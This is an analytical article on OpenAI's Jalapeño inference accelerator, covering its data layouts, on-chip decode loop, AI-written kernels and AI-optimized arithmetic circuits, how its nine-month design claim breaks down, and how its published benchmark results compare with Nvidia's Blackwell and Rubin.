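| Slot number, digit worth 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Core number, digit worth 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Core number, digit worth 2 | 2 | 0 |

In slot 1, core 3 holds the element at row 2, column 3. The core number 3 splits into 2 + 1, and these two core digits give row 2, column 2. The slot digit then shifts this by one column.

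In this layout, each core holds a block of two rows by two columns. Blocked layouts are the most common kind in Gluon, according to Triton's *Tensor Layouts*. The next operation might instead need each core to hold a full row:

| Matrix row | Cores holding columns 0 to 3, block layout | Cores holding columns 0 to 3, row layout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
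| 2 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Eight of the 16 elements are already in the right core, and the other eight have to move. For example, the element at row 2, column 3 moves from core 3 to core 2. Because each layout is a small matrix of zeros and ones, the compiler can find every move by multiplying one layout by the inverse of the other. On Jalapeño, each move between cores crosses a network, so it helps to know which moves are necessary.

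The system combines shifts with XOR, which compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. In the example, XOR gives the same results as addition, but it also allows more useful arrangements. Suppose a memory has four banks that can each deliver one number at a time. If the element at row r, column k goes in bank r XOR k, column 0 uses banks 0, 1, 2 and 3, and column 1 uses banks 1, 0, 3 and 2. Every row also uses all four banks, so the chip can read any row or column without needing two numbers from the same bank.

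Before Linear Layouts, Triton's developers had to write conversions between layouts case by case. Ten layouts can require 90 conversions, one for each ordered pair. Zhou and colleagues found that layouts were involved in 12% of the bugs filed for Triton. On GPUs, Linear Layouts made kernels 7% faster on average across 265 test cases, and 40% faster at best.

For a new chip, the more important benefit may be that engineers can define layouts without changing the compiler's core. OpenAI mentioned a feature called TensorInfo that records layouts explicitly, and Shan and colleagues think it contains the layouts designed for Jalapeño. The method works with sizes that are powers of two, which suits a chip with 64 slices and a rack with 128 chips.

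### Keeping the decode loop on the chip

In a conventional system, an ordinary processor tells the accelerator which kernels to run. Each launch takes a little time, which matters most when the batch is small and each kernel finishes quickly. If each of DeepSeek R1's 61 layers needed ten kernels and each launch added two microseconds of waiting, the delays would total about 1.2 milliseconds per token, nearly as long as Jalapeño's fastest time for a whole token. (The ten kernels and two microseconds are invented for illustration.)

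Engineers can avoid most of these launches by combining a model's operations into one large program, called a megakernel. OpenAI's version, nicknamed "gigakernel", also loops on the chip. TechInsights describes it as containing the entire inference loop. OpenAI hasn't published the details, but decoding could work like this:

1. The host processor starts the kernel once.
2. The cores pass the latest token through every layer and add its keys and values to the KV cache.
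3. The chip chooses the next token.
4. The kernel returns to step 2 and repeats until the answer is complete.

The host still delivers new requests and collects finished answers, but it no longer directs every step. However, one program must coordinate every operation in the model, which makes that program harder to write and debug.

OpenAI can test kernels in a simulator, "chilisim", before running them on a chip, which helps a team with few chips and many kernels to try. Shan and colleagues report that the simulator is accurate to within 5% of measured hardware, but they don't say which workloads this covers. With that error, it could rank two kernels in the wrong order if their speeds differed by less than about 10%. It is therefore most useful for rejecting slow kernels, while tests on real chips are needed to choose between close ones.

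### Kernels written by AI

OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño to be easy for AI to program. The chip makes the location of data and the communication between cores explicit, so an AI system can search through possible arrangements, which would be slow and tedious to do by hand. Engineers start with a correct kernel, and the AI system then looks for faster ways to place the data and schedule the work. Automatic correctness checks and a sanitizer, a tool for catching programming errors, help prevent a faster kernel from giving wrong answers.

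People closely guided the early kernel work, but OpenAI later gave more of it to a larger internal version of Codex. OpenAI used Codex with a model called GPT-Astra to get the three open-weight models running at high performance within two months. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote efficient kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. Codex also ported the game Doom to the chip from prompts alone.

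OpenAI's clearest measurement covers selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS. The AI-generated versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts. OpenAI says these figures do not apply to the full model. The effect on the whole model depends on how much of its running time the blocks take up:

whole-model speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the blocks' original share of the running time and s is their speedup. The whole model would run 1.25 to 1.36 times faster if the blocks took 60% of the time, but only 1.11 to 1.15 times faster if they took 30%. OpenAI also chose which blocks to report. The human experts had worked with actual silicon for only a few months, and experts with years of experience on the chip would probably be harder to beat.

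The software improved quickly in the weeks before the August announcement. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some speed settings in less than two weeks. In eight days, the team also went from splitting a model across 8 chips to splitting it across 32.

### Does this weaken CUDA's advantage?

Shan and colleagues argue that CUDA's advantage is "potentially dead" because OpenAI can get new models running on its own chip so quickly. They also point out that Nvidia finished Rubin's design a month before OpenAI finished Jalapeño's, but hasn't let them test Rubin and publish the results. They take this as a sign that Rubin's software is immature, which is weak evidence because Nvidia could have other reasons to refuse.

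TechInsights, however, wrote after Hot Chips that the maturity of Jalapeño's software "remains a weak point". OpenAI's August announcement partly supports this, since it listed "maturing the software" among the work left to do before deployment. The software's throughput doubled in two weeks, which shows that OpenAI can improve it quickly but also that it isn't yet mature.

Besides kernels, a production service needs software to route requests, schedule work and decide which KV caches to keep. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*, most of this overhead doesn't show up in OpenAI's August tests, which used single, fixed-size requests. It does show up in AgentX, a newer benchmark that replays long sessions with AI agents. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe sessions with contexts of more than a million tokens and a cache that supplies over 95% of the input. Shan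 and colleagues had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño by late August.

A small gap in this software can have a large effect. AMD's software long lacked a function for copying many pieces of data between the GPU and the host processor in one batch. Long agent sessions may need to store KV caches in the host's memory, and SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* explains that the missing function made this very inefficient. A test with short, fixed requests would not have revealed the problem. GPU users benefit from one another's work, such as the more than 50 improvements that AgentX's partners contributed to eight software projects, but OpenAI has to find and fix most of Jalapeño's problems itself.

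Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues that Nvidia's advantage was never really about CUDA. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he says DeepSeek shaped its model's experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper, and that Google's TPUs struggle to run the model. He made the same point about Kimi and other Chinese open models, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人* ("SemiAnalysis founder"). If he is right, better programming tools alone won't make every chip run these models well. But Jalapeño ran both DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 quickly, even though its matrix engine resembles a TPU's. Its support for smaller matrix shapes may have helped as much as its software.

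AI-written kernels could help other chipmakers too, including Nvidia. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* calls AI coding agents and the shift to inference the first credible threats to CUDA, but suggests they may also give Nvidia its next advantage. OpenAI plans to offer its internal version of Codex to business customers, who could use it to write kernels for any chip.

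So far, OpenAI has shown that a company with leading AI models and its own kernel engineers can get selected models running well without CUDA in a few months, but most companies don't have those resources. In a November 2026 report on the startup Luminal, Wheatley still described CUDA as a "virtually impenetrable barrier" for Nvidia's rivals. Luminal had just raised $23 million for a compiler that tries many ways of running a model on a chip, measures each one and generates code for the fastest.

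## Was it really designed in nine months, and how much did AI do?

OpenAI's models wrote kernels for Jalapeño once the chip existed, and OpenAI says they also helped design it in nine months. Nine months is plausible for the period from the first RTL code to tape-out, but the whole project took much longer. Most of the published detail about AI's role concerns smaller circuits, not time saved.

### The stages of a chip project

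| Stage | What engineers do | When, for Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choose the number formats, memory, cores and network | From mid-2024 |
| RTL | Describe the circuits in code | From about February 2025 |
| Verification | Check that the code does what the architects intended | Until tape-out |
| Physical design | Turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires | Until tape-out |
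| Tape-out | Send the layout to the factory | November 2025 |
| First silicon | Receive and test the first samples | From about late May 2026 |
| Qualification | Test whether the chips stay reliable under heat, ageing and small manufacturing differences | Under way in August 2026 |
| Production | Make the chip in volume | First deployment planned by the end of 2026 |

Two of these dates are estimates. February 2025 is nine months before the tape-out, and late May 2026 is based on Shan and colleagues' report that the team had spent about three months with silicon by late August.

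The stages overlap. Engineers start verifying the first blocks while colleagues are still writing others, and if a signal in the layout arrives too late, they may have to revise the RTL. Verification usually takes more work than writing the code, because a mistake that reaches the factory can delay the chip by months and require an expensive new set of masks, the templates for printing the circuits.

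About six months passed between the tape-out and the first samples. Making a wafer takes hundreds of steps, and the finished die still has to go into a package with its memory. Better design software can do little to shorten this part of the schedule.

### Nine months or 16?

In June, OpenAI said the chip took nine months "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out". At Hot Chips in August, its engineers counted from the first RTL. The two descriptions agree only if "initial design" means the first RTL, which leaves out most of the work on the architecture. Shan and colleagues give 16 months, but they count from the first hires, about seven months before the first RTL, so both figures can be right.

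| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL | Tape-out | 9 months |
| First hires | Tape-out | 16 months |
| First RTL | First samples | About 15 months |
| First RTL | Planned deployment, end of 2026 | About 22 months |
| First hires | Planned deployment, end of 2026 | About 29 months |

The announcement's claim of nine months from "design to production" therefore understates the time by more than a year if production means making chips for use in data centers. OpenAI was still working on production qualification in late August, nine months after tape-out.

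The design also kept changing after the nine months, since the November tape-out was only for A0. Shan and colleagues expect B0 to do 25% more work per watt, which is a large gain for a revision. First chips often need a revision, but the team may also have saved some improvements for B0 to keep A0 on schedule.

OpenAI believes this was the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced, high-performance ASIC. In its copy of the announcement, Broadcom says only that it "may be", and TechTime used the same wording in its headline, *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. Nobody outside the industry can easily check either claim, because chip companies seldom publish the date of their first RTL.

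Custom AI chips usually take several years, according to Futurum Group. Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. That would put a typical project at 18 months from first RTL to tape-out if the claim refers to the nine months, or 32 months from the first hires if it refers to the 16 months. Either would make Jalapeño unusually fast, but "several years" normally includes architecture and often production, so comparing it with nine months exaggerates the difference.

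Google's first TPU is a useful comparison because it was also its company's first AI accelerator. Google's engineers designed, built and deployed it in 15 months in the mid-2010s, without help from language models. Jalapeño will have taken about 22 months from first RTL to deployment if OpenAI meets its target. But the first TPU was a far simpler chip, made with an older manufacturing process and without HBM. It shows that a small, experienced team can build a simple chip quickly, but we can't infer from it how long a chip as complex as Jalapeño should take.

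### What the models changed

TechTime pointed out that, as of June, the companies hadn't disclosed which engineering tasks AI had helped with. Greg Brockman had described AI's role in general terms in an October 2025 podcast, quoted in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. He said engineers take components that people have already optimized "and just pour compute into it", and the model finds further improvements. He said this had led to "massive area reductions" and uncovered changes that would have taken human designers weeks to find.

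OpenAI published the details in November 2026. The team began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) ("AI begins to optimize its own 'brain'"), a Chinese news report on the publication. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it was far weaker than the models that later wrote the chip's kernels.

The models worked on the chip's arithmetic circuits. They changed the vector unit's adders, multipliers, number-format conversion logic, and pipelines. They also redesigned the matrix unit's floating-point circuits and its low-precision circuits for dot products, which multiply pairs of numbers and add the results.

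Floating-point numbers have a significand and an exponent, as in 1.5 × 2³. To add 1 × 2¹ to this number, a circuit first shifts the smaller number so that the exponents match, giving 0.25 × 2³. It then adds the significands to get 1.75 × 2³, or 14, and may have to shift and round the result. The circuitry for shifting and rounding takes up more space than the circuitry for the addition itself, and designers can arrange it in many ways. The models found a version of one adder that was about 15% smaller and still took two clock cycles.

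A pipeline divides a calculation like this into stages, each lasting one clock cycle, or about 0.59 nanoseconds at 1.7 GHz. Registers between the stages store the unfinished results, so the circuit can start on new numbers before it has finished the old ones. Moving the boundary between two stages can reduce how many bits the registers have to store. Removing a stage eliminates its registers but leaves less time for the remaining logic.

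One multiplier went from two cycles to one and also became about 15% smaller. That is a better result than the adder's, because making a circuit faster usually means making it larger. A shorter delay helps most when the next operation needs the result before it can start.

| Part | Reduction in cell area | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | About 15% | From two cycles to one |
| One adder | About 15% | Two cycles, unchanged |
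| Whole vector unit | About 13% | Not stated |
| Whole matrix unit | About 10% | Not stated |

The figures for whole units are OpenAI's estimates of the combined effect of the models' changes. An earlier report, in August, gave 8% for the vector unit instead of 13%. The later figure may include more changes or be measured from a different starting point.

### How engineers check and measure a rewrite

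A smaller circuit is useless if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a circuit has three one-bit inputs, a, b and c, and calculates (a AND b) OR (a AND c). This takes three logic gates. A model could suggest a AND (b OR c), which takes two and always gives the same result. It could also suggest a AND (b XOR c), which takes two gates as well but is wrong in one case. When a is 0, all three versions give 0. When a is 1, they give:

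| b | c | Original | With OR | With XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The wrong circuit would pass a test that skipped the last row. With three inputs, engineers can try all eight combinations. But a multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

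Engineers instead use formal equivalence checking. The software feeds the same inputs to the old and new circuits, combines their outputs with XOR, and tries to prove mathematically that the result is never 1. If the circuits differ, the software can produce an input that reveals the error.

Some rewrites need extra checks. When a multiplier delivers its result a cycle earlier, the checker has to compare outputs from different cycles, and engineers have to make sure the surrounding circuits read the result at the new time. Changing the order of floating-point additions can also change the rounding. With eight significant bits, as in BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Circuits that add in these two orders aren't equivalent, even though the second is more accurate here. A designer who wants such a change has to test its effect on accuracy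 separately.

To measure the savings, engineers run synthesis software, which translates RTL into standard cells, small ready-made circuits of known area and speed, such as a logic gate or a one-bit register. The software adds up the cells' areas and estimates whether every signal can arrive within a clock cycle. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's models can run Synopsys's design tools to check that a change preserves the circuit's function and to compare power, speed and area. A model can therefore try a change and use the result to try again without waiting for an engineer.

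Cell area doesn't include all the space between cells, and a circuit that looks smaller after synthesis may need more wiring in the final layout. It also covers only part of the die, which has to hold caches and network circuits as well. If the matrix units originally took up 30% of the die and the vector units 10%, the reported savings would free 4.3% of it, or about 36 square millimetres. (OpenAI hasn't published the real shares, so these are invented for illustration.)

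OpenAI says the first manufactured chips confirmed the improvements. Working chips can show that the new circuits give correct results at full speed, but the percentages compare the new design with the earlier one, and OpenAI hasn't reported manufacturing a version without the changes.

The savings matter more on Jalapeño than on a small chip. Its die is already close to the reticle limit, so the engineers could add arithmetic units only by shrinking something else. Making each matrix unit 10% smaller lets about 11% more fit in the same space. OpenAI said in August that the optimized circuits had let it fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule. The extra speed should help most in prefill, since memory and communication usually limit decode.

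### Work on AMD's chips

OpenAI has since used the same approach on AMD's chips. Its models rewrote the RTL for important, already heavily optimized blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area. It says the work took less than five months and would normally take about a year.

PPA combines three measurements, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the formula behind the 14%. The choice can make a big difference. Suppose a rewrite makes a block 5% faster and cuts both its power and its area by 5%. Averaging the three improvements gives 5%. Dividing performance by power times area gives a much larger figure:

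1.05 ÷ (0.95 × 0.95) = 1.16

The same rewrite could therefore count as a 5% or a 16% improvement. The 14% is also the best result for any block, so, as 凤凰网 points out, it doesn't mean the whole GPU improved by 14%.

AMD's use of the results is stronger evidence than the percentage. It included some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture and added others to the design files for future versions. A company with its own experienced designers would be unlikely to risk manufacturing a chip with changes it didn't trust. AMD also verified improvements to an important block of its next flagship processor, though these were smaller, with single-digit PPA gains.

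The AMD project also gives a rough measure of time saved, unlike the area figures for Jalapeño. If the work would otherwise have taken 12 months, finishing in five was at least 2.4 times as fast. But the 12 months is an estimate of how long the same progress usually takes, not a measurement of a second team working without AI. The comparison also covers only the optimization of existing blocks, and a new chip needs much more work than that.

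### Can newer models design a whole processor?

OpenAI tested several generations of its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processors. Both use RISC-V, a set of processor instructions that anyone may use for free. The models had to increase the throughput of the existing design in one task and write the RTL for a new processor from a specification in the other. The results cover 9,881 scored runs.

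GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, scored highest on average at improving both processors when each run could use about 112,000 tokens. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that the models available for OpenAI's next chips are much better at this work than GPT-4o was in early 2025.

All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from scratch than when they improved an existing one. On OpenAI's normalized scale, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because a new design could leave out features such as performance counters and some extra instructions. Leaving out features makes a processor easier to speed up. OpenAI wants future tests to require more features, limit the area and check the timing after physical synthesis, which takes the layout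 into account.

The models may also have seen the code for both processors during training, since it is public. Even a flawless result would cover only a tiny part of what Jalapeño required. Its designers had to get 64 slices, two internal networks and six stacks of memory to work together, with no finished version to consult.

OpenAI is now working with Synopsys, one of the largest makers of chip-design software, on a model called GPT-Synopsys. Uko (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, that the model will operate the design tools itself. This could save more time than smaller multipliers do, because engineers spend much of a project running these tools, reading the reports and fixing the problems they find. OpenAI announced the collaboration long after Jalapeño's tape-out, so it played no part in the nine-month design.

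### Why was the project so fast?

OpenAI's June announcement attributed the fast design to close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's experience implementing chips, and OpenAI's own AI models. SemiAnalysis accepts that AI sped up the design, but adds that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic decisions and had an excellent team, so the short schedule "comes as no surprise".

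In its August account, OpenAI says AI models explored possible implementations and shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification. Brockman told CNBC that the amount of time they saved "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. Both statements come from a company that sells these models, and neither gives the time saved in weeks or months.

Even a reliable count of the hours saved wouldn't show how much earlier the chip was finished. If a model saves three weeks on a multiplier while another team needs two more months to verify the network, the tape-out date doesn't change. Faster verification would probably have shortened the schedule more than better arithmetic circuits did, but OpenAI has published far more detail about the circuits.

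Broadcom's contribution is easier to identify. It supplied a packaging process and circuit blocks that could well have taken OpenAI more than nine months to develop itself. If OpenAI was faster than Broadcom's other customers, though, this help can't be the only reason, because they get it too.

Working closely with OpenAI's model researchers probably prevented delays, because late changes to the requirements can force engineers to redo finished work. Jalapeño's architects could ask the people designing the models and get an answer the same day. They could also test proposed circuits on real workloads early, when the design was still easy to change.

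Some of the pragmatic decisions are visible in the chip. Leaving out support for training removed many requirements. The 64 core slices presumably share one design, so engineers could perfect one slice and repeat it. The network uses Ethernet switches that Broadcom already sells. Several senior engineers had worked on Google's TPUs, and they chose a similar matrix engine.

A well-funded team can also speed up design by running thousands of simulations in parallel, exploring several layouts at once, and paying its partner to assign more engineers. OpenAI hasn't said what it spent on the design.

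No published comparison isolates AI's contribution. Measuring it would require a similar team to design the same chip without the models, or at least a detailed record of which tasks held up the schedule and how long each took. Jalapeño's second generation won't settle the question either, because its designers have an existing chip to build on as well as better models.

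## How fast and efficient is it?

In the newest published measurements, from November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin, Jalapeño's main rival, produced more than 10 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the older GB300 on a test that imitates AI agents at work. OpenAI has published no Jalapeño results for that or any other agent test, and no measurements of the B0 stepping.

The public evidence on Jalapeño still comes from the August test of A0 samples. At peak, the samples did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems and returned answers 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell is fairly well supported for short requests, but its comparison with Rubin is much less certain.

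### How the August test worked

OpenAI used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark of AI systems serving open-weight models. The test sends requests with prompts of nominally 8,000 tokens and answers of nominally 1,000, and repeats this at different levels of concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once. At a concurrency of 1, the whole system serves a single user.

ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI's engineers chose each model for a different reason. GPT-OSS 120B, the smallest, tests how short the delays can get. DeepSeek R1 is well suited to speculative decoding, and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion weights, shows how well the system scales across many chips.

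The engineers compared Jalapeño with the best InferenceX results for other accelerators as of July 2026. These included AMD's MI355X, but the detailed figures compare Jalapeño only with Nvidia's GB200 (on GPT-OSS) and GB300 (on the other two models). TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out that OpenAI gave no GB300 figure for GPT-OSS, so part of Jalapeño's lead on that model may come from being compared with an older system.

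InferenceX measures both throughput, the number of tokens per second for all users together, and speed per user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calls the latter interactivity and defines it as the inverse of the time per output token. A delay of 5 milliseconds between tokens, for example, means 200 tokens per second for each user. Raising the concurrency usually increases throughput and lowers interactivity, so each system produces a curve, not a single score. An invented example shows how to read one:

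| Setting | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10,000 |
| B | 60 | 7,000 |
| C | 50 | 5,000 |
| D | 150 | 1,000 |

An operator has no reason to choose C, because B is better on both measures. A, B and D form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved on one measure without losing on the other. OpenAI says Jalapeño is on the frontier for all three models across the range it tested, meaning no comparison system offered more throughput per kilowatt at the same speed.

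A claim that one chip is "twice as efficient" as another is always based on particular points on two curves, and the ratio can be very different at other points.

### OpenAI's results

In each cell with two figures, Jalapeño's comes first.

| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | 85,448 / 44,960 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 18,195 / 11,862 |
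| Jalapeño's advantage | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| End-to-end latency | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 1.56 s / 5.31 s |
| Jalapeño's advantage | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Minimum time between tokens | 0.69 ms / 1.87 ms | 1.43 ms / 5.90 ms | 1.44 ms / 5.48 ms |
| Jalapeño's advantage | 2.7 times | 4.1 times | 3.8 times |
| Highest tokens per second per user | 1,459 / 535 | 700 / 169 | 694 / 182 |

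OpenAI supplied these figures, and the SemiAnalysis analysts who watched the runs did not run the full set of tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* notes that the figures are still OpenAI's and repeats TNW's advice from June to treat vendors' benchmarks with suspicion until independent numbers arrive. The speeds are unlikely to be invented, because the analysts were present, but OpenAI could still have chosen favourable models and settings.

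The August figures support OpenAI's June claim that the chip would clearly beat existing hardware in performance per watt, at least compared with Blackwell.

The throughput figures count prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. The prompts were eight times as long as the answers, so only about one token in nine belongs to an answer. Jalapeño's peak of 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt on DeepSeek therefore includes about 2,200 answer tokens. Both figures count only the chip's rated power. Host processors, switches and other equipment bring the total to about 1.26 kilowatts per chip, which lowers the answer rate to around 1,200 tokens per second per kilowatt. All three rates describe the same run, so a result from another benchmark can look many times better or worse just because its publisher counted tokens or power differently.

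On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño has a much smaller advantage in total latency than in time between tokens. At 0.69 milliseconds per token, it generates a thousand tokens in 0.69 seconds, so about a third of a second of its total latency is spent processing the prompt and waiting. The GB200 would take 1.87 seconds to generate a thousand tokens, which is more than its total latency of 1.80 seconds, so either the answers averaged slightly under 1,000 tokens or the figures come from different runs.

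If the figures come from the same runs, the GB200 probably started answering sooner than Jalapeño did. Jalapeño would have started sooner only if answers averaged fewer than about 650 tokens, far below the nominal length. OpenAI hasn't published the time to first token, which would settle this. At Hot Chips, its engineers preferred to measure the time to the last token, which matters more for agents.

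Less is known about OpenAI's own models. Shan and colleagues report a demonstration in which the Codex programming tool ran on a model nicknamed "5.3 Codex Spark" at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens per second. OpenAI told the Hot Chips audience that Jalapeño can get below one millisecond per token on frontier models at an economical throughput, but it gave no figures. In the public tests, only GPT-OSS was that fast.

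### Does Jalapeño still lead per chip?

OpenAI divided each system's throughput by the rated power of its accelerator packages: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by the same ratings gives the throughput per package:

| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second | Nvidia, tokens per second | Jalapeño as a multiple of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 54,000 (GB200) | 1.11 |
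| DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 | 16,500 (GB300) | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 (GB300) | 0.77 |

A GB300 package does more work than a Jalapeño on both of the larger models. TechRadar puts the GB300's lead at 20 to 25%, but OpenAI's figures show 20% on DeepSeek and 30% on Kimi. TechRadar also sees some cherry-picking in OpenAI's decision to publish ratios per kilowatt instead of per chip.

But a package isn't a very meaningful unit either, because the GB300's contains two large compute dies and Jalapeño's contains one. The GB300 also has exactly twice the power rating, so Jalapeño's lead per compute die is the same as its lead per kilowatt, 1.7 times on DeepSeek and 1.5 times on Kimi. Throughput per package matters most to an operator with plenty of electricity but limited space or network connections. OpenAI is short of electricity instead, so throughput per kilowatt is a reasonable basis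 for its own decisions.

Rated power only approximates actual consumption. Using Jalapeño's measured draw of 550 watts or less would raise its throughput per kilowatt by at least 27%. OpenAI did not use the measured draw in the comparison, and it published no matching measurement for Nvidia's chips, which may also have drawn less than their rating. If Jalapeño used 550 watts, a GB300 would have to use only about 720 watts, roughly half its rating, to match Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt on Kimi.

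The equipment around the chips could make a bigger difference. A full Jalapeño installation needs about 80% more power than its chip packages are rated for. If the other equipment in a GB300 system added only 40%, a figure assumed here for illustration, Jalapeño's lead on Kimi would shrink from 1.5 times to about 1.2 times. SemiAnalysis tried to account for this by comparing throughput per megawatt drawn from the utility. By that measure, Shan and colleagues found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell "across almost all scenarios", and its peak on GPT-OSS was still nearly double the GB200's.

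### Why some of the leads are 50 to 100 times

OpenAI also compared throughput at the highest speed per user that the Nvidia system could reach. This produced by far the largest ratios:

| Model | Tokens per second per user | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per second per kilowatt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 535 | 22,935 | 427 | 54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 169 | 12,258 | 118 | 104 |
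| Kimi K2.5 | 182 | 6,744 | 120 | 56 |

At these speeds, the Nvidia systems are at the end of their curves and deliver about 1% of their peak throughput. Shan and colleagues identify the GB200's point on GPT-OSS as a concurrency of 1, which means a whole group of GPUs was processing one request. Jalapeño can match that speed while still batching many users together, and it keeps 27% of its peak throughput on GPT-OSS, 37% on Kimi and 62% on DeepSeek.

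In the DeepSeek figures, a user who receives 169 answer tokens per second accounts for about 1,500 tokens per second, including the prompt. The GB300 system processes 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, so it needs about 13 kilowatts of rated GPU power, or about nine GPUs, to serve one such user. Jalapeño serves roughly eight such users per kilowatt.

It would make no sense to run a large service on GB300s at that setting, so Jalapeño is not 104 times as efficient in ordinary use. The ratio also depends heavily on where the GB300's curve ends. If OpenAI had chosen a slightly higher speed, the GB300 could not have reached it and there would have been no ratio. The comparison does show that Jalapeño can offer a very fast service without losing too much throughput, whereas a GB300 without speculative decoding can't.

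On Kimi, Jalapeño's lead grows as speed per user rises, from 1.5 times at peak throughput to 56 times at 182 tokens per second per user. At 100 tokens per second per user, Shan and colleagues put it more than nine times ahead of the next best chip. Their figure is per megawatt, not per kilowatt of rated chip power, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two, but it fits the trend.

In its summary, OpenAI gives a lower figure, saying that Jalapeño performs 2.1 to 4.1 times better on "highly interactive workloads". The 4.1 matches the ratio of minimum times between tokens on DeepSeek. The 2.1 doesn't match any figure in the detailed results, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated that number.

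### What happens when Nvidia uses multi-token prediction?

The results above use single-token prediction (STP) for both Jalapeño and the Nvidia baselines. ServeTheHome's live report from Hot Chips says at one point that the Nvidia baselines use multi-token prediction (MTP), but OpenAI labels all three main comparisons as STP. The report also describes a separate DeepSeek test in which only the GB300 used MTP, which may explain the discrepancy.

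That separate test is closer to how operators use Nvidia's systems. Jalapeño still led, with about 1.5 times the peak throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times lower end-to-end latency.

| DeepSeek R1 comparison | Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt | Jalapeño's lead in latency |
|---|---|---|
| Both use STP | 1.7 times | 3.6 times |
| Jalapeño uses STP, GB300 uses MTP | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |

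These ratios imply that MTP cut the GB300's latency from 5.99 seconds to about 3.6 seconds but raised its peak throughput by only about 10%. MTP helps most when a system has few users, because the arithmetic units then have spare capacity to check the proposed tokens. At peak throughput, the units are already busy, and checking tokens that the model rejects wastes some of their time.

Jalapeño should benefit from MTP too. OpenAI expects it to reduce latency by another three to five times at the same efficiency. The engineers described a system in which the draft model proposes seven tokens at a time, so each pass of the large model produces up to eight. If each proposal is right with probability p, regardless of the others, the average number of tokens per pass is:

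1 + p + p² + … + p⁷ = (1 − p⁸) ÷ (1 − p)

| Chance that each proposal is right | Average tokens per pass |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 3.1 |
| 80% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 5.7 |

A gain of three to five times is therefore plausible if roughly 70 to 85% of the draft model's proposals are correct, ignoring the time it takes to write them. That time matters especially on a chip that already needs only 1.43 milliseconds per token, and prefill doesn't get any faster. In OpenAI's comparison, MTP reduced the GB300's total latency by a factor of only about 1.65, though the GB300 may have used a different number of proposals. OpenAI hasn't yet published a Jalapeño result with MTP.

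### How does it compare with Rubin?

Blackwell has older memory than Jalapeño. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300's GPUs, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). That puts a GB300 package at 7 to 8 terabytes per second, about half of Jalapeño's bandwidth, and its power rating is twice as high. Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" because of the older memory, and say a custom chip like Jalapeño should win. Rubin is the closer match, and Nvidia was starting to ship it in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

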